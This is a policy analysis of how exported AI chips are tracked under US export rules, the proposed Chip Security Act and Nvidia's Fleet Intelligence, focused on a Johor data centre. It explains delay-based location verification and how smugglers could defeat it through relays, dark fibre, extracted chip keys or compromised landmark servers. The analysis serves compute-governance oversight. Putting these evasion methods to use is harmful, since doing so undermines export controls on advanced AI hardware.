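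Disposal needs stricter evidence than Golden Sentry can usually get. Little may remain of a missile after someone fires it, but a failed chip still exists. The provider could return it to the manufacturer or have a witness watch its destruction, and BIS would close the entry only after receiving proof. Otherwise the provider could easily sell a chip and report it as failed and scrapped. Suppose the Johor data centre has about 45 failures in a year, as expected, and the provider falsely reports another 50. The reported failure rate would roughly double, to about 0.95%, which should prompt questions. Five false reports a year would be hard to distinguish from the genuine failures unless BIS demanded the broken chips.

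Chips are also easier to count than most of the weapons in these audits, because they stay in racks in a powered, guarded building and running them doesn't use them up. The poor results from Ukraine therefore probably understate what a similar programme could achieve in Malaysia. The pre-war results from Israel are a better guide, and they suggest that a full yearly count will fall behind unless someone pays for enough inspectors.

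### How a chip buyer differs from an army

Under Golden Sentry, the recipient is a state that has signed an agreement with the United States and has a defence ministry and an American embassy in its capital. Because it usually wants more weapons, the United States has leverage even after delivery. In 2020 the Inspector General recommended that the Defense Security Cooperation Agency stop supporting further supplies of night-vision devices to Ukraine until Ukraine reported losses on time. The Inspector General's office later closed the recommendation as implemented.

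A cloud provider that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips has a similar reason to cooperate, but a shell company that needs only one shipment does not, and unlike a state it can dissolve. The provider's home government may not have promised the United States anything about the chips either. An American official who wanted to inspect the racks in Johor would need Malaysia's permission to work there and the provider's consent, which could perhaps be a condition of its licence.

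Even between governments, breaking a promise about how arms will be used does not automatically lead to a penalty. The State Department investigates suspected violations, but it relies mainly on the Defense Department to find them. The Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations in February 2025, according to GAO's *State Department Should Improve Investigations and Reporting of Foreign Partners’ End-Use Violations* (2025).

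The biggest difference between these weapons and AI chips is that people can use chips remotely. Someone has to hold a Stinger to fire it, so if an inspector finds the missile in a Ukrainian depot with the right serial number, nobody in another country is using it. If the missile is missing, the inspector at least knows that something has happened. A chip in Johor would pass every count even while a company in Shenzhen was using it.

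Golden Sentry offers little help with verifying use because its strongest methods, counting serial numbers and inspecting storage, check only possession and security. GAO recommended in 2022 that the State and Defense Departments evaluate whether the programme gives reasonable assurance that recipients use American arms for their intended purpose. As of December 2025, they had not done so.

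## What US rules require of those who hold exported chips

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November, covers the remote use of chips abroad. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to any foreign data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. It also requires licences for most shipments to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

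### How a licence stands in for ownership

US export law covers three kinds of move. An export takes a chip out of the United States, a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, and a transfer (in-country) changes its user or use within a single foreign country. When a move needs a licence, whoever makes the move must get it. The new rule applies to a company that has the chips even if it had no part in the original sale, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the American law firm Morrison Foerster. The Johor provider can have obligations to BIS even though it bought its chips through a reseller and may never have dealt with the agency.

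The law also covers many chips that have never been in the United States, because a BIS foreign direct product rule applies to certain chips made abroad with American technology. The National Law Review (2026) explains that a controlled chip stays controlled after someone builds it into a foreign-made server. Export law normally doesn't cover foreign goods with only a small share of American content, but a reseller who knows of a prohibited use can't rely on that allowance for these chips.

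A licence can also set terms for the foreign holder's conduct. In a January rule on chip exports to China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026), BIS made it a condition that the recipient rigorously check its customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Such a term serves some of the same purposes as the property clause in a defence contract. When no licence is needed, the supplier must still notify the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's approval, so a provider that has received the notice would struggle to claim it did not know.

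A government has stronger remedies when it owns the equipment. The Air Force can tell a repair company to return an Air Force oscilloscope. But the chips in Johor belong to the provider, so BIS has to rely on penalties and its power to block later shipments.

### The 12-million threshold

A supplier needs a licence when it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that gives restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or will do so. Aggregate TPP is the TPP of all the chips added together. For H100s the sum is:

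12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s to such companies without crossing the threshold. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so 95 servers are enough to cross it, and the Johor data centre has 1,250. Faster chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers, which the National Law Review puts at 334 for Nvidia's B200s and 223 for its B300s. Unless BIS raises the threshold, each new generation of chips will make the rule stricter.

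TPP measures speed, so the threshold on its face does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A tenant renting 700 H100s all year would stay below it, and one renting 800 for a week would exceed it, though the first tenant could do far more computing.

BIS adds up all the access that restricted-country companies have at a data centre, as WilmerHale explains. If two Chinese tenants rent 400 H100s each, the data centre exceeds the threshold, even though neither tenant's chips would exceed it alone. BIS also adds up access across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. A provider that ran sites in Johor and Singapore as one pool therefore couldn't avoid the rule by giving a tenant 500 chips at each.

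A tenant could still try to rent 700 chips from each of three unconnected providers. No single provider would exceed the threshold, and each might not know about the other rentals. Training one large model this way would be awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and a network that joined the sites closely enough might make them count as linked. Running a finished model would be much easier, since each site can answer its own share of the requests.

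The rule also covers indirect access. Suppose a Singaporean company with no Chinese owner rents the chips and trains a model on them for a client in Beijing. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule applies if the exporter has reason to know about this. Supplying a model to a company from a restricted country also counts. Read literally, this could include the American developer whose model runs in Johor, if its regional clients include Chinese companies.

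Data centres in the United States fall outside the rule because nobody has exported their chips. The same Chinese tenant could rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule. However, WilmerHale finds no exception for data centres that US companies run abroad.

### What a supplier has to find out

"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies from restricted countries own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

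Because of this, the confidentiality agreements that protected many Malaysian operators' business before November may now stop them from getting their next delivery of chips.

Suppliers and operators can write some of the missing powers into their contracts. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's note, recommends clauses that ban resale to companies from restricted countries and give the right to audit a customer, suspend its service or end the contract. The Defense Department has similar rights over its contractors, but private companies might not want to use theirs against a good customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not provide the information or protection that companies now need.

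### Chips already installed

The rule also applies when the chips stay where they are. Suppose the Johor provider had no Chinese customers when its chips arrived, but in 2027 it wants to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese customer. BIS treats the change from a permitted to a restricted use as a transfer (in-country), so the provider needs a licence before it begins the service.

A data centre that was already serving such customers above the threshold has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The provider in Johor is in this position because its tenant rents several thousand chips. If it continues serving the tenant without a licence, it may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS has not identified which prohibition these licences would give relief from. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear which existing arrangements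 qualify for the 90 days.

BIS now maintains that a 2023 control already required a licence when a restricted-country company remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. In Johor the threshold would be just over 5,000 chips. If the tenant rents 3,000, only the new rule applies, but if it rents 6,000, BIS would probably regard the original shipments as violations. BIS wants companies in that position to disclose the violations voluntarily. A provider with such a tenant can't easily apply for a licence without also revealing the earlier conduct.

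The exemption for commercial recommender systems covers only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose. According to Katten, the report that a supplier must file includes the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier made. Katten also notes an apparent conflict in the rule. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but in the preamble BIS says that operators serving them need a licence after 90 days. Katten advises companies to confirm the exemption is available before relying on it.

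### Five countries and a monthly report

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exemption for approved companies, but BIS's summary of the rule lists only the five. The Commerce Department can add other countries. When reviewing an application, BIS considers the strength of the destination's own export controls and how well its government cooperates on enforcement.

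The Johor provider's supplier would therefore need a licence to supply it with another 1,000 H100s, even if the provider had no Chinese tenants. The supplier would not need one to supply the same chips to Amazon or Microsoft for a data centre next door, because recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement, though not from the 12-million threshold.

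In exchange for the exemption, the supplier has to report its shipments to BIS every month. The report is due by the first business day of the following month. It covers:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock code and export classification
- its TPP, the quantity and the date.

The reports give BIS a useful record of sales, but they don't include serial numbers. A stock code identifies only a type of product, so BIS could not use the reports to detect a swap of one H100 for another. Each report covers a single transaction, and the supplier doesn't have to update it when a chip fails and goes back to the manufacturer.

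### The dispute over legal authority

BIS had long given cloud companies different advice. In guidance that WilmerHale quotes, the agency wrote that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its regulations. It reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. For example, when a company in Shenzhen rents an H100 in Johor, the chip stays in Johor and the company receives the results of calculations.

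BIS now calls the remote-access control "a logical extension of existing controls". The best argument for this view is that BIS has always been able to restrict a shipment because of what the recipient will do with it. If a supplier asks to send 1,000 chips to a data centre whose main customer will be Chinese, BIS can treat the rental as the chips' end use and refuse. The argument is weaker for chips already abroad. When the Johor provider signs a new tenant, nothing crosses a border, and the provider is only selling a service that BIS used to consider outside its rules.

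Critics can also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of BIS's powers, to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through cloud services. BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the change. That support would be awkward for BIS in court, though it doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm authority they believe they already have. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by mid-November 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

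The claim about past conduct looks more vulnerable than the new rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data-centre deals "contestable", and a provider facing a penalty for a rental in 2024 could cite BIS's own guidance in its defence. The government itself may not have been united. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies over whether to issue it. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that an executive order has substituted for "artificial intelligence".)

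Even if a court limited BIS's power over rentals, BIS could probably still refuse to license the provider's next purchase. That would matter to a company that replaces its chips every few years, but much less to one that had all the chips it needed.

### What lapsed with the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally ended a programme meant to keep closer track of data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the programme in October 2024 through its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which let data centres get approval in advance and then receive chips more quickly. BIS planned to review each applicant thoroughly, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The operator might have to provide detailed information about its customers and security, and the host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe there.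 It seems approved operators also had to give BIS inventory logs and half-yearly reports.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the programme as part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that the rule split the approval into two types, "universal" and "national". A universal approval, open to companies with headquarters in certain countries, would have let a company build data centres around the world under a single authorisation.

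The Diffusion Rule also sorted countries into tiers. It allowed a customer to receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new threshold is less than half of that, but it applies to the computing a data centre provides to companies from restricted countries rather than to a customer's yearly chip purchases.

The formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule changed little in practice, because BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The repeal did remove the approval programme for data centres, although an older, more general programme for trusted foreign buyers remains. Under the data-centre programme, BIS would have assessed the operator directly and obtained a promise from the host government. The November rule instead leaves much of the checking to suppliers, who make money from selling the chips.

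### The Chip Security Act

None of these rules requires a supplier to confirm that a chip is still where it was delivered, but the Chip Security Act would. In August 2025, Michigan congressman Huizenga set out a version as a discussion draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), and he offered a longer text ten months later. Both texts would have added the measure to a larger bill.

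The June text, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, keeps the main idea but gives the Commerce Department more discretion:

| | August 2025 draft | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What the security mechanism must do | Permit verification of the chip's location | Enable reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory | Optional for the Commerce Department to require |
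| What triggers a report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The mechanism's failure to confirm that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern, including evidence of tampering |
| Notice to Congress before a waiver | 7 days | 30 days |

Under the 2025 draft, an exporter that learned that the wrong Malaysian company held a chip in Johor would have had to report it promptly. The 2026 text might not require a report, because the chip would still be in Malaysia and the duty applies to destinations such as China. The 2026 text is stricter about chips that stop responding. Under the 2025 draft, the exporter might have had no "credible information" that anything was wrong, and so no duty to report. Under the 2026 text, it might have to report that it could not confirm the chip's location after a reasonable time for repairs, if the Commerce Department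 decided to require reports at all.

Both versions define a security mechanism broadly. It could be software that times a chip's replies to a trusted landmark server, or a periodic inspection of the data centre. In some cases an American company that controls the chips could meet the requirement by certifying that it has accounted for all of them. The law would therefore not necessarily require a tracking feature on every chip. The 2026 text also allows different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so BIS could accept a certificate from Microsoft in Ireland and demand more from a neocloud in Johor.

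Neither version would require the department to mandate a "kill switch", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The 2026 text also would not require it to mandate location features that need physical changes to the hardware.

Under the June text, once the act becomes law, the Commerce Department would have 210 days to report to Congress on the available mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue the final rule. The duty would then apply when someone exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. On that wording, the 10,000 H100s already in Johor would not need a mechanism while they stayed with the same user for the same use.

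An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee is only a request for a vote, which the committee can refuse. The duties in the June text would bind companies only if both chambers passed them and the president signed the bill. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the measure would have to be reintroduced in the next Congress if the current one ended without passing it.

### A central chip registry

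The June text would also let the Commerce Department create what amounts to a central chip registry, though it would not require one. The department could record the location and current end user of each exported chip, and could verify the chips' ownership and location. The US and Malaysian governments both lack such a record now.

The drafters had trouble deciding who would supply the information. The 2025 draft would have required it from holders of an export licence or other authorisation. A margin note in that draft reads, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The June text partly resolves that question by extending the duty to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution, export, licensed transfer, "physical security" or "oversight".

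For the Johor chips, that would probably cover Nvidia, the server builder, the reseller and the provider. If the provider rented space from a colocation operator, the operator might be covered too, since it guards the building. A list this broad would make it harder for each party to claim that keeping the record was someone else's job, as happened with the F-35 parts. It could also produce four conflicting reports about one chip, so BIS would still need to decide whose report counted.

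The list does not clearly include the tenant. BIS would learn the name of the "current end-user" mainly from the provider, which may know only the company that signed the contract. A registry could therefore contain the wrong user even if its information about the chip was accurate.

The registry might also miss older chips. The department could include any covered chip in it, but its power to demand information concerns chips that someone is exporting, reexporting or transferring. A provider that bought its chips in 2025 and has not moved them might argue that it has nothing to report. If that argument succeeded, the registry would start with a large gap that would close only as companies replaced their hardware.

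Privacy law is another obstacle. Some countries restrict the transfer of business or personal data abroad, and the June text tells the Commerce Department to work out how the regulations would apply in those countries. A complete registry would also help spies and thieves by showing where the largest collections of AI chips were and who relied on them.

### How chip holders compare with contractors and armies

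Holders of exported chips have a different mix of duties than contractors and foreign armies do. The last column below covers the November rule but not the proposals in the Chip Security Act.

| Condition | Contractor with US property | Army with US missiles | Cloud provider abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim on the holder | Ownership and a contract | Agreement with the recipient state | Export law, whose reach over rented computing is in dispute |
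| Telling items apart | Serial numbers if officials require them | Serial numbers for 19 sensitive types | Product codes and quantities in some supplier reports |
| Record and reports | Contractor records items and reports losses | Embassy staff or the army count items, and the army reports losses | Supplier keeps records of customer checks, and provider seeks a licence for a restricted use |
| Outside check | Government reviews of the property system | Embassy inspections | Mainly the supplier's review of the provider's checks |
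| Cost of failure | Government usually bears the loss | Possible loss of future arms | Penalties and possible loss of future chips |

The property and arms rules cover the objects themselves better than their use, while the BIS rule does almost the reverse. It requires detailed information about customers and their owners but no regular count of the chips in Johor. It would probably be more effective at exposing a declared Chinese tenant than at detecting that 500 chips had left in a lorry.

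The penalties may be the rule's best feature, though they depend on someone noticing the violation. A cloud provider that breaks export law faces punishment and may be unable to buy the chips its business depends on. Suppliers can be penalized too, so they have a reason to ask difficult questions even though they want the sale.

A serial-number registry with inspections would supply much of what the November rule lacks. It would also need the new rule's customer checks, because a registry of objects would have the same gap as the missile counts.

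### What a host government can add

Malaysia's planned disclosure law would require data centre operators to disclose information, so it could produce a record that doesn't rely on chip sellers. Malaysia's power over its data centres does not depend on what an American court decides about rented computing.

The two governments could then compare their figures. Suppose licences and monthly reports showed that suppliers had sent 50,000 advanced AI chips to Malaysia in a year, while data centres there declared imports of only 46,000. Some of the missing 4,000 might be in warehouses or on ships, but officials would know they had a gap to explain. Neither government could find that gap from its own records. At first, the comparison would work only for new shipments, because the American licence requirement for Malaysia began in November 2026.

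The US government is giving host countries reasons to cooperate. BIS will weigh a government's export controls when deciding on licences, and the Commerce Department has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip limits on countries that tolerate evasion. But Malaysia has reason to be careful, because a strict disclosure law could drive away the Chinese companies that lease most of Johor's capacity.

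A national total would not reveal which data centre had the missing chips. Officials would need a declaration from each site, with serial numbers that they could match to the suppliers' shipping records.

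## Verifying a chip's location by timing its replies

A declaration with serial numbers would tell officials where the operator says its chips are. They could remotely test a claim that a chip is in Johor using delay-based location verification. They would send the chip a message, and a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, would time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply can only come from near the server.

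Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating chips because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

### From a signature to a distance

A test of one chip in Johor would go as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and keeps the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the chip's signatures, but only the secret key can produce them.
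2. A landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that the server has never used before, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. The server turns the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be new each time. Otherwise the provider could record a chip's replies, sell the chip and play the recording back from a laptop in Johor.

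The calculation in the last step is:

greatest distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

The formula includes a half because the signal covers the distance twice. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most ½ × 4 × 200 = 400 km from Singapore. A circle of that radius includes Johor, Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, even over a perfectly straight fibre.

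A cautious official would use the speed of light in empty space, 300 km per millisecond, because radio signals travel through air faster than light travels through glass. The circle's radius then grows to 600 km and the minimum reply time for Shenzhen falls to about 17 milliseconds, so a 4-millisecond reply is still far too fast to have come from Shenzhen.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses the same formula and describes the result as one-sided evidence. An operator can delay a reply or send it by a roundabout route, but can't make the signal travel faster than physics allows, so this kind of cheating only makes a chip look farther away. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km, which includes both Johor and Shenzhen. A slow reply is therefore only weak evidence that a chip has left Johor, and it doesn't indicate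 whether the chip has stayed out of China.

### How precise the answer is

The measured time includes the time the chip spends signing its reply, and each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the calculated maximum distance. If a chip 30 km from the server takes 10 milliseconds to sign, the test can show only that it is within 1,030 km. Officials can safely subtract only the shortest time in which anyone could produce the signature. If they subtract 10 milliseconds and a smuggler finds a way to sign in two, the chip could be 800 km farther away than they think.

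Cables also rarely follow a straight line. If the cable is twice as long as the direct route, a chip 100 km away will look as though it could be up to 200 km away. This upper limit is still correct, but less useful.

Placing landmarks closer to the chips helps with both problems, because the routes are shorter and fewer machines handle the message on the way. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the method located a recent Nvidia B200 to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, and an older V100, whose nearest honest landmark was farther away, to within 298 km. A landmark in the same building could in principle locate a chip much more precisely.

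When several landmarks time the same chip, each measurement limits it to a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, in which software converts each delay into an estimated distance and searches for the location that best fits the estimates. This may locate an honest operator's chip more precisely, but a dishonest operator could delay the replies to selected landmarks and shift the estimate towards a false location. With the overlap method, added delay can't rule out the chip's true location, because it only makes the circles bigger.

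Timing over ordinary networks is unlikely to show whether a chip is in Johor or Singapore, however many landmarks there are, because only a narrow strait separates them. US export law treats them as separate destinations, so a provider could move chips between them without permission and still pass the check. The method is much better at showing that chips are not in China, which is what the US government mostly wants to know.

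### What the chip's signature adds

The signature comes from attestation, a feature that manufacturers built for other security purposes. According to Nvidia, its version starts when a program on the server requests measurements of the chip's configuration and its firmware, the basic software that controls it. The chip signs these measurements using certificates that trace back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with the values expected for genuine firmware and returns a pass or a fail. Intel offers a second service for customers who also want to check the server around the chip.

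Checking the firmware guards against someone altering it to give misleading answers. The signature also identifies the chip far more reliably than a sticker does. The dummy servers in the 2026 smuggling case had serial-number labels, but they could not have produced valid signatures because dummies have no keys. A provider that borrowed 500 chips for the week of an inspection would also fail the check, since the borrowed chips would sign with the wrong keys.

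Timing and attestation together therefore provide evidence for the first two claims, that a chip is at its stated location and that it is the chip on the record. Like a count of serial numbers, they provide no evidence about the customer.

### The H100 prototype and the likely cost

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed the accurate location of chips as an "open challenge". Since then, researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the timing method on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the landmarks in that demonstration ran on Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on Google's machines. Governments might be able to rent landmarks instead of building them, though they would have to trust Google about where its machines were. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary", and it is some way from withstanding a dishonest operator.

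They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, assuming 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Spread over 100,000 chips, the yearly cost is $25 to $125 per chip, which is very little for hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The figures come from a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, so they are not an independent check on his argument. They also leave out the staff needed to investigate chips that fail the test.

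People disagree more about how long it would take. An early version of the Chip Security Act set a 180-day deadline. Transformer reports that some critics consider this unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. But James Petrie, a computing security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia's documentation shows that the necessary key is already in its processors. If he is right, existing chips mainly need new firmware, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has estimated could take as little as six months.

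Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet its tracking requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. The representatives may not have meant that timing would work, since the bill would also accept inspections and company statements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, described the tracking requirements in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

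### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, mainly to help data centres manage their chips. The operator installs an open-source program on each server, where it can read the machine's settings but can't change them. The program collects data on power, temperature, workload, errors and software versions, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

The service also uses attestation to check, daily or whenever the operator asks, that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. It offers these checks only for Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, it provides only monitoring. If the Johor provider installed the service, Nvidia would receive a stream of data about 10,000 H100s but no signed proof that they were the right ones. This seems to be a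 limitation of the service rather than the chip, because the prototype used the H100's own attestation.

It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes location. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that Nvidia had developed software to estimate a chip's position from operating data and network delays. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia confirmed it was working on a timing method, which would reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. But Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes no timing test. A newly enrolled machine appears as "Unassigned" until the operator puts it in a "Compute Zone", a group that can represent a data centre, a state or a country.

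Unlike a measured delay, which is evidence about the chip, a zone chosen from a menu is only the operator's declaration. The Johor provider could leave 500 servers listed in a zone called "Johor" after sending them to Shenzhen. Nvidia might notice that their network addresses had changed, but an operator can disguise those by routing the traffic through another machine.

### The requirement of 30 November

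Early in November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian companies to enrol in Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. On 30 November it announced a wider requirement for neoclouds outside the United States. They must use the tool to verify which chips they have and where they are, for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery.

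Participation was voluntary before this requirement. When the software first appeared, Jacobs judged it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to take part (*Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). The requirement takes that choice away from neoclouds. But Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor that imports the chips legally into a third country and re-exports them to China. Such a company isn't a neocloud and has no data centre to monitor, so the requirement would barely affect it.

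Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, or about ten data centres the size of the one in Johor. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that this number reflects how widely customers have installed the tool, not how well it detects diversion. Nvidia's announcement gave neither a compliance date nor the exact method the company would use to verify location in an audit. Until Nvidia discloses that method, nobody outside the company can tell whether the requirement amounts to delay-based verification or well-organised self-reporting.

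Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee three days after the announcement. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that this time he told the committee's chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He placed the problem far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer".

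Huang's opening statement presented Fleet Intelligence as new technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That describes the tool's purpose, but an example of a diversion it had caught, or a test in which people tried to fool it, would be more persuasive.

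Huang's testimony about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, was more informative. He had earlier said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed deployed. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren called this a lie, citing reports that some had turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). In reply to the committee's questions, Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating. But he also said that Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). A manufacturer can count only the chips that its customer lets it see, and one count soon goes out of date. Frequent timing tests would keep the information current, but the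 customer would still have to keep the chips connected.

### Ways to defeat the test

To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor, a smuggler might first try a relay, a computer in Johor that receives each challenge and passes it on to the chip. This fails if officials set a strict time limit, because the challenge still has to reach Shenzhen and the signature has to come back.

Smugglers might be able to pass a timing check if its limit is loose. Avellar and Grunewald warn that they could shorten the delay by using dark fibre, which is spare cable that a company can lease for its own traffic. Such a line can't carry signals faster than light, but it can avoid the detours and queues of the public internet. If officials accepted any reply within 30 milliseconds, to allow for slow connections, a chip in Shenzhen with a fast and nearly straight private line could in principle pass. A limit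 of 10 milliseconds would rule this out, but it would also fail more chips that are where they should be and have poor connections. Dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries make a strict limit more practical.

Stealing the key is a more serious attack. Someone who extracted it from an H100 could load it onto an ordinary computer in Johor, which would answer every challenge correctly while the chip was in China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies this as the main security problem with locating chips remotely. Since each chip has its own key, a smuggler with 500 chips would need to extract 500 keys, unless a design flaw exposed many at once.

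One proposed defence is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which puts the AI chip and a secure processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The chip could destroy itself if someone tried to open the enclosure to get the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that development would take one to two years, and producing the enclosures and fitting them to existing chips would take another.

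An attacker could also take over the landmark server and make it report any reply time. Officials could reduce this risk by requiring two nearby landmarks, run by different organisations, to agree. A distant honest landmark would help little, because the operator could delay the chip's replies to it until that landmark's circle was large enough to overlap the false one.

The test also needs the chip to be running and connected, so it can't locate a chip in a crate, a warehouse or a switched-off server. This is a large gap, since smugglers often divert chips before they reach a data centre. Officials could narrow it by setting a deadline for each chip's first reply. If a supplier shipped 1,000 chips to Johor and only 900 had replied a month later, someone would have to explain the other 100. By then it might be too late to stop the shipment, and the buyer might no longer exist.

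Some older chips have no usable attestation feature, and others have a suitable key but may need a firmware update that a dishonest operator has no reason to install. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* offers a partial solution for rented chips that don't give customers access to attestation. It combines a timing test with a physical fingerprint, a set of measurable features that distinguish a chip from others of the same model. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) also covers this approach. A fingerprint gives weaker guarantees than a secret key, and the method works best with operators who cooperate.

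Officials could also test a data centre as a whole. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests giving it a calculation that only a large number of chips in one place could finish in time. This could show that the Johor site still had thousands of working chips, though not that they were the ones on the record. The chips could not run paying work during the test.

### Whether a location check is a backdoor

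In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips. The American tracking bill seems to have added to their concern. Nvidia answered that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways around a system's security) and argued that building either would be a bad idea.

In a timing test, a server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server uses the delay to estimate how far away the chip is. The test does not let the server see the customer's data or turn the chip off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a more private version, in which the device measures the delay itself and reveals only that it is "in an allowable area".

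Nvidia defends Fleet Intelligence on similar grounds. Customers install the program themselves, can inspect its code and can see what it collects. Nvidia says the program can't act as a kill switch. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia therefore couldn't switch off its chips if it found them in China.

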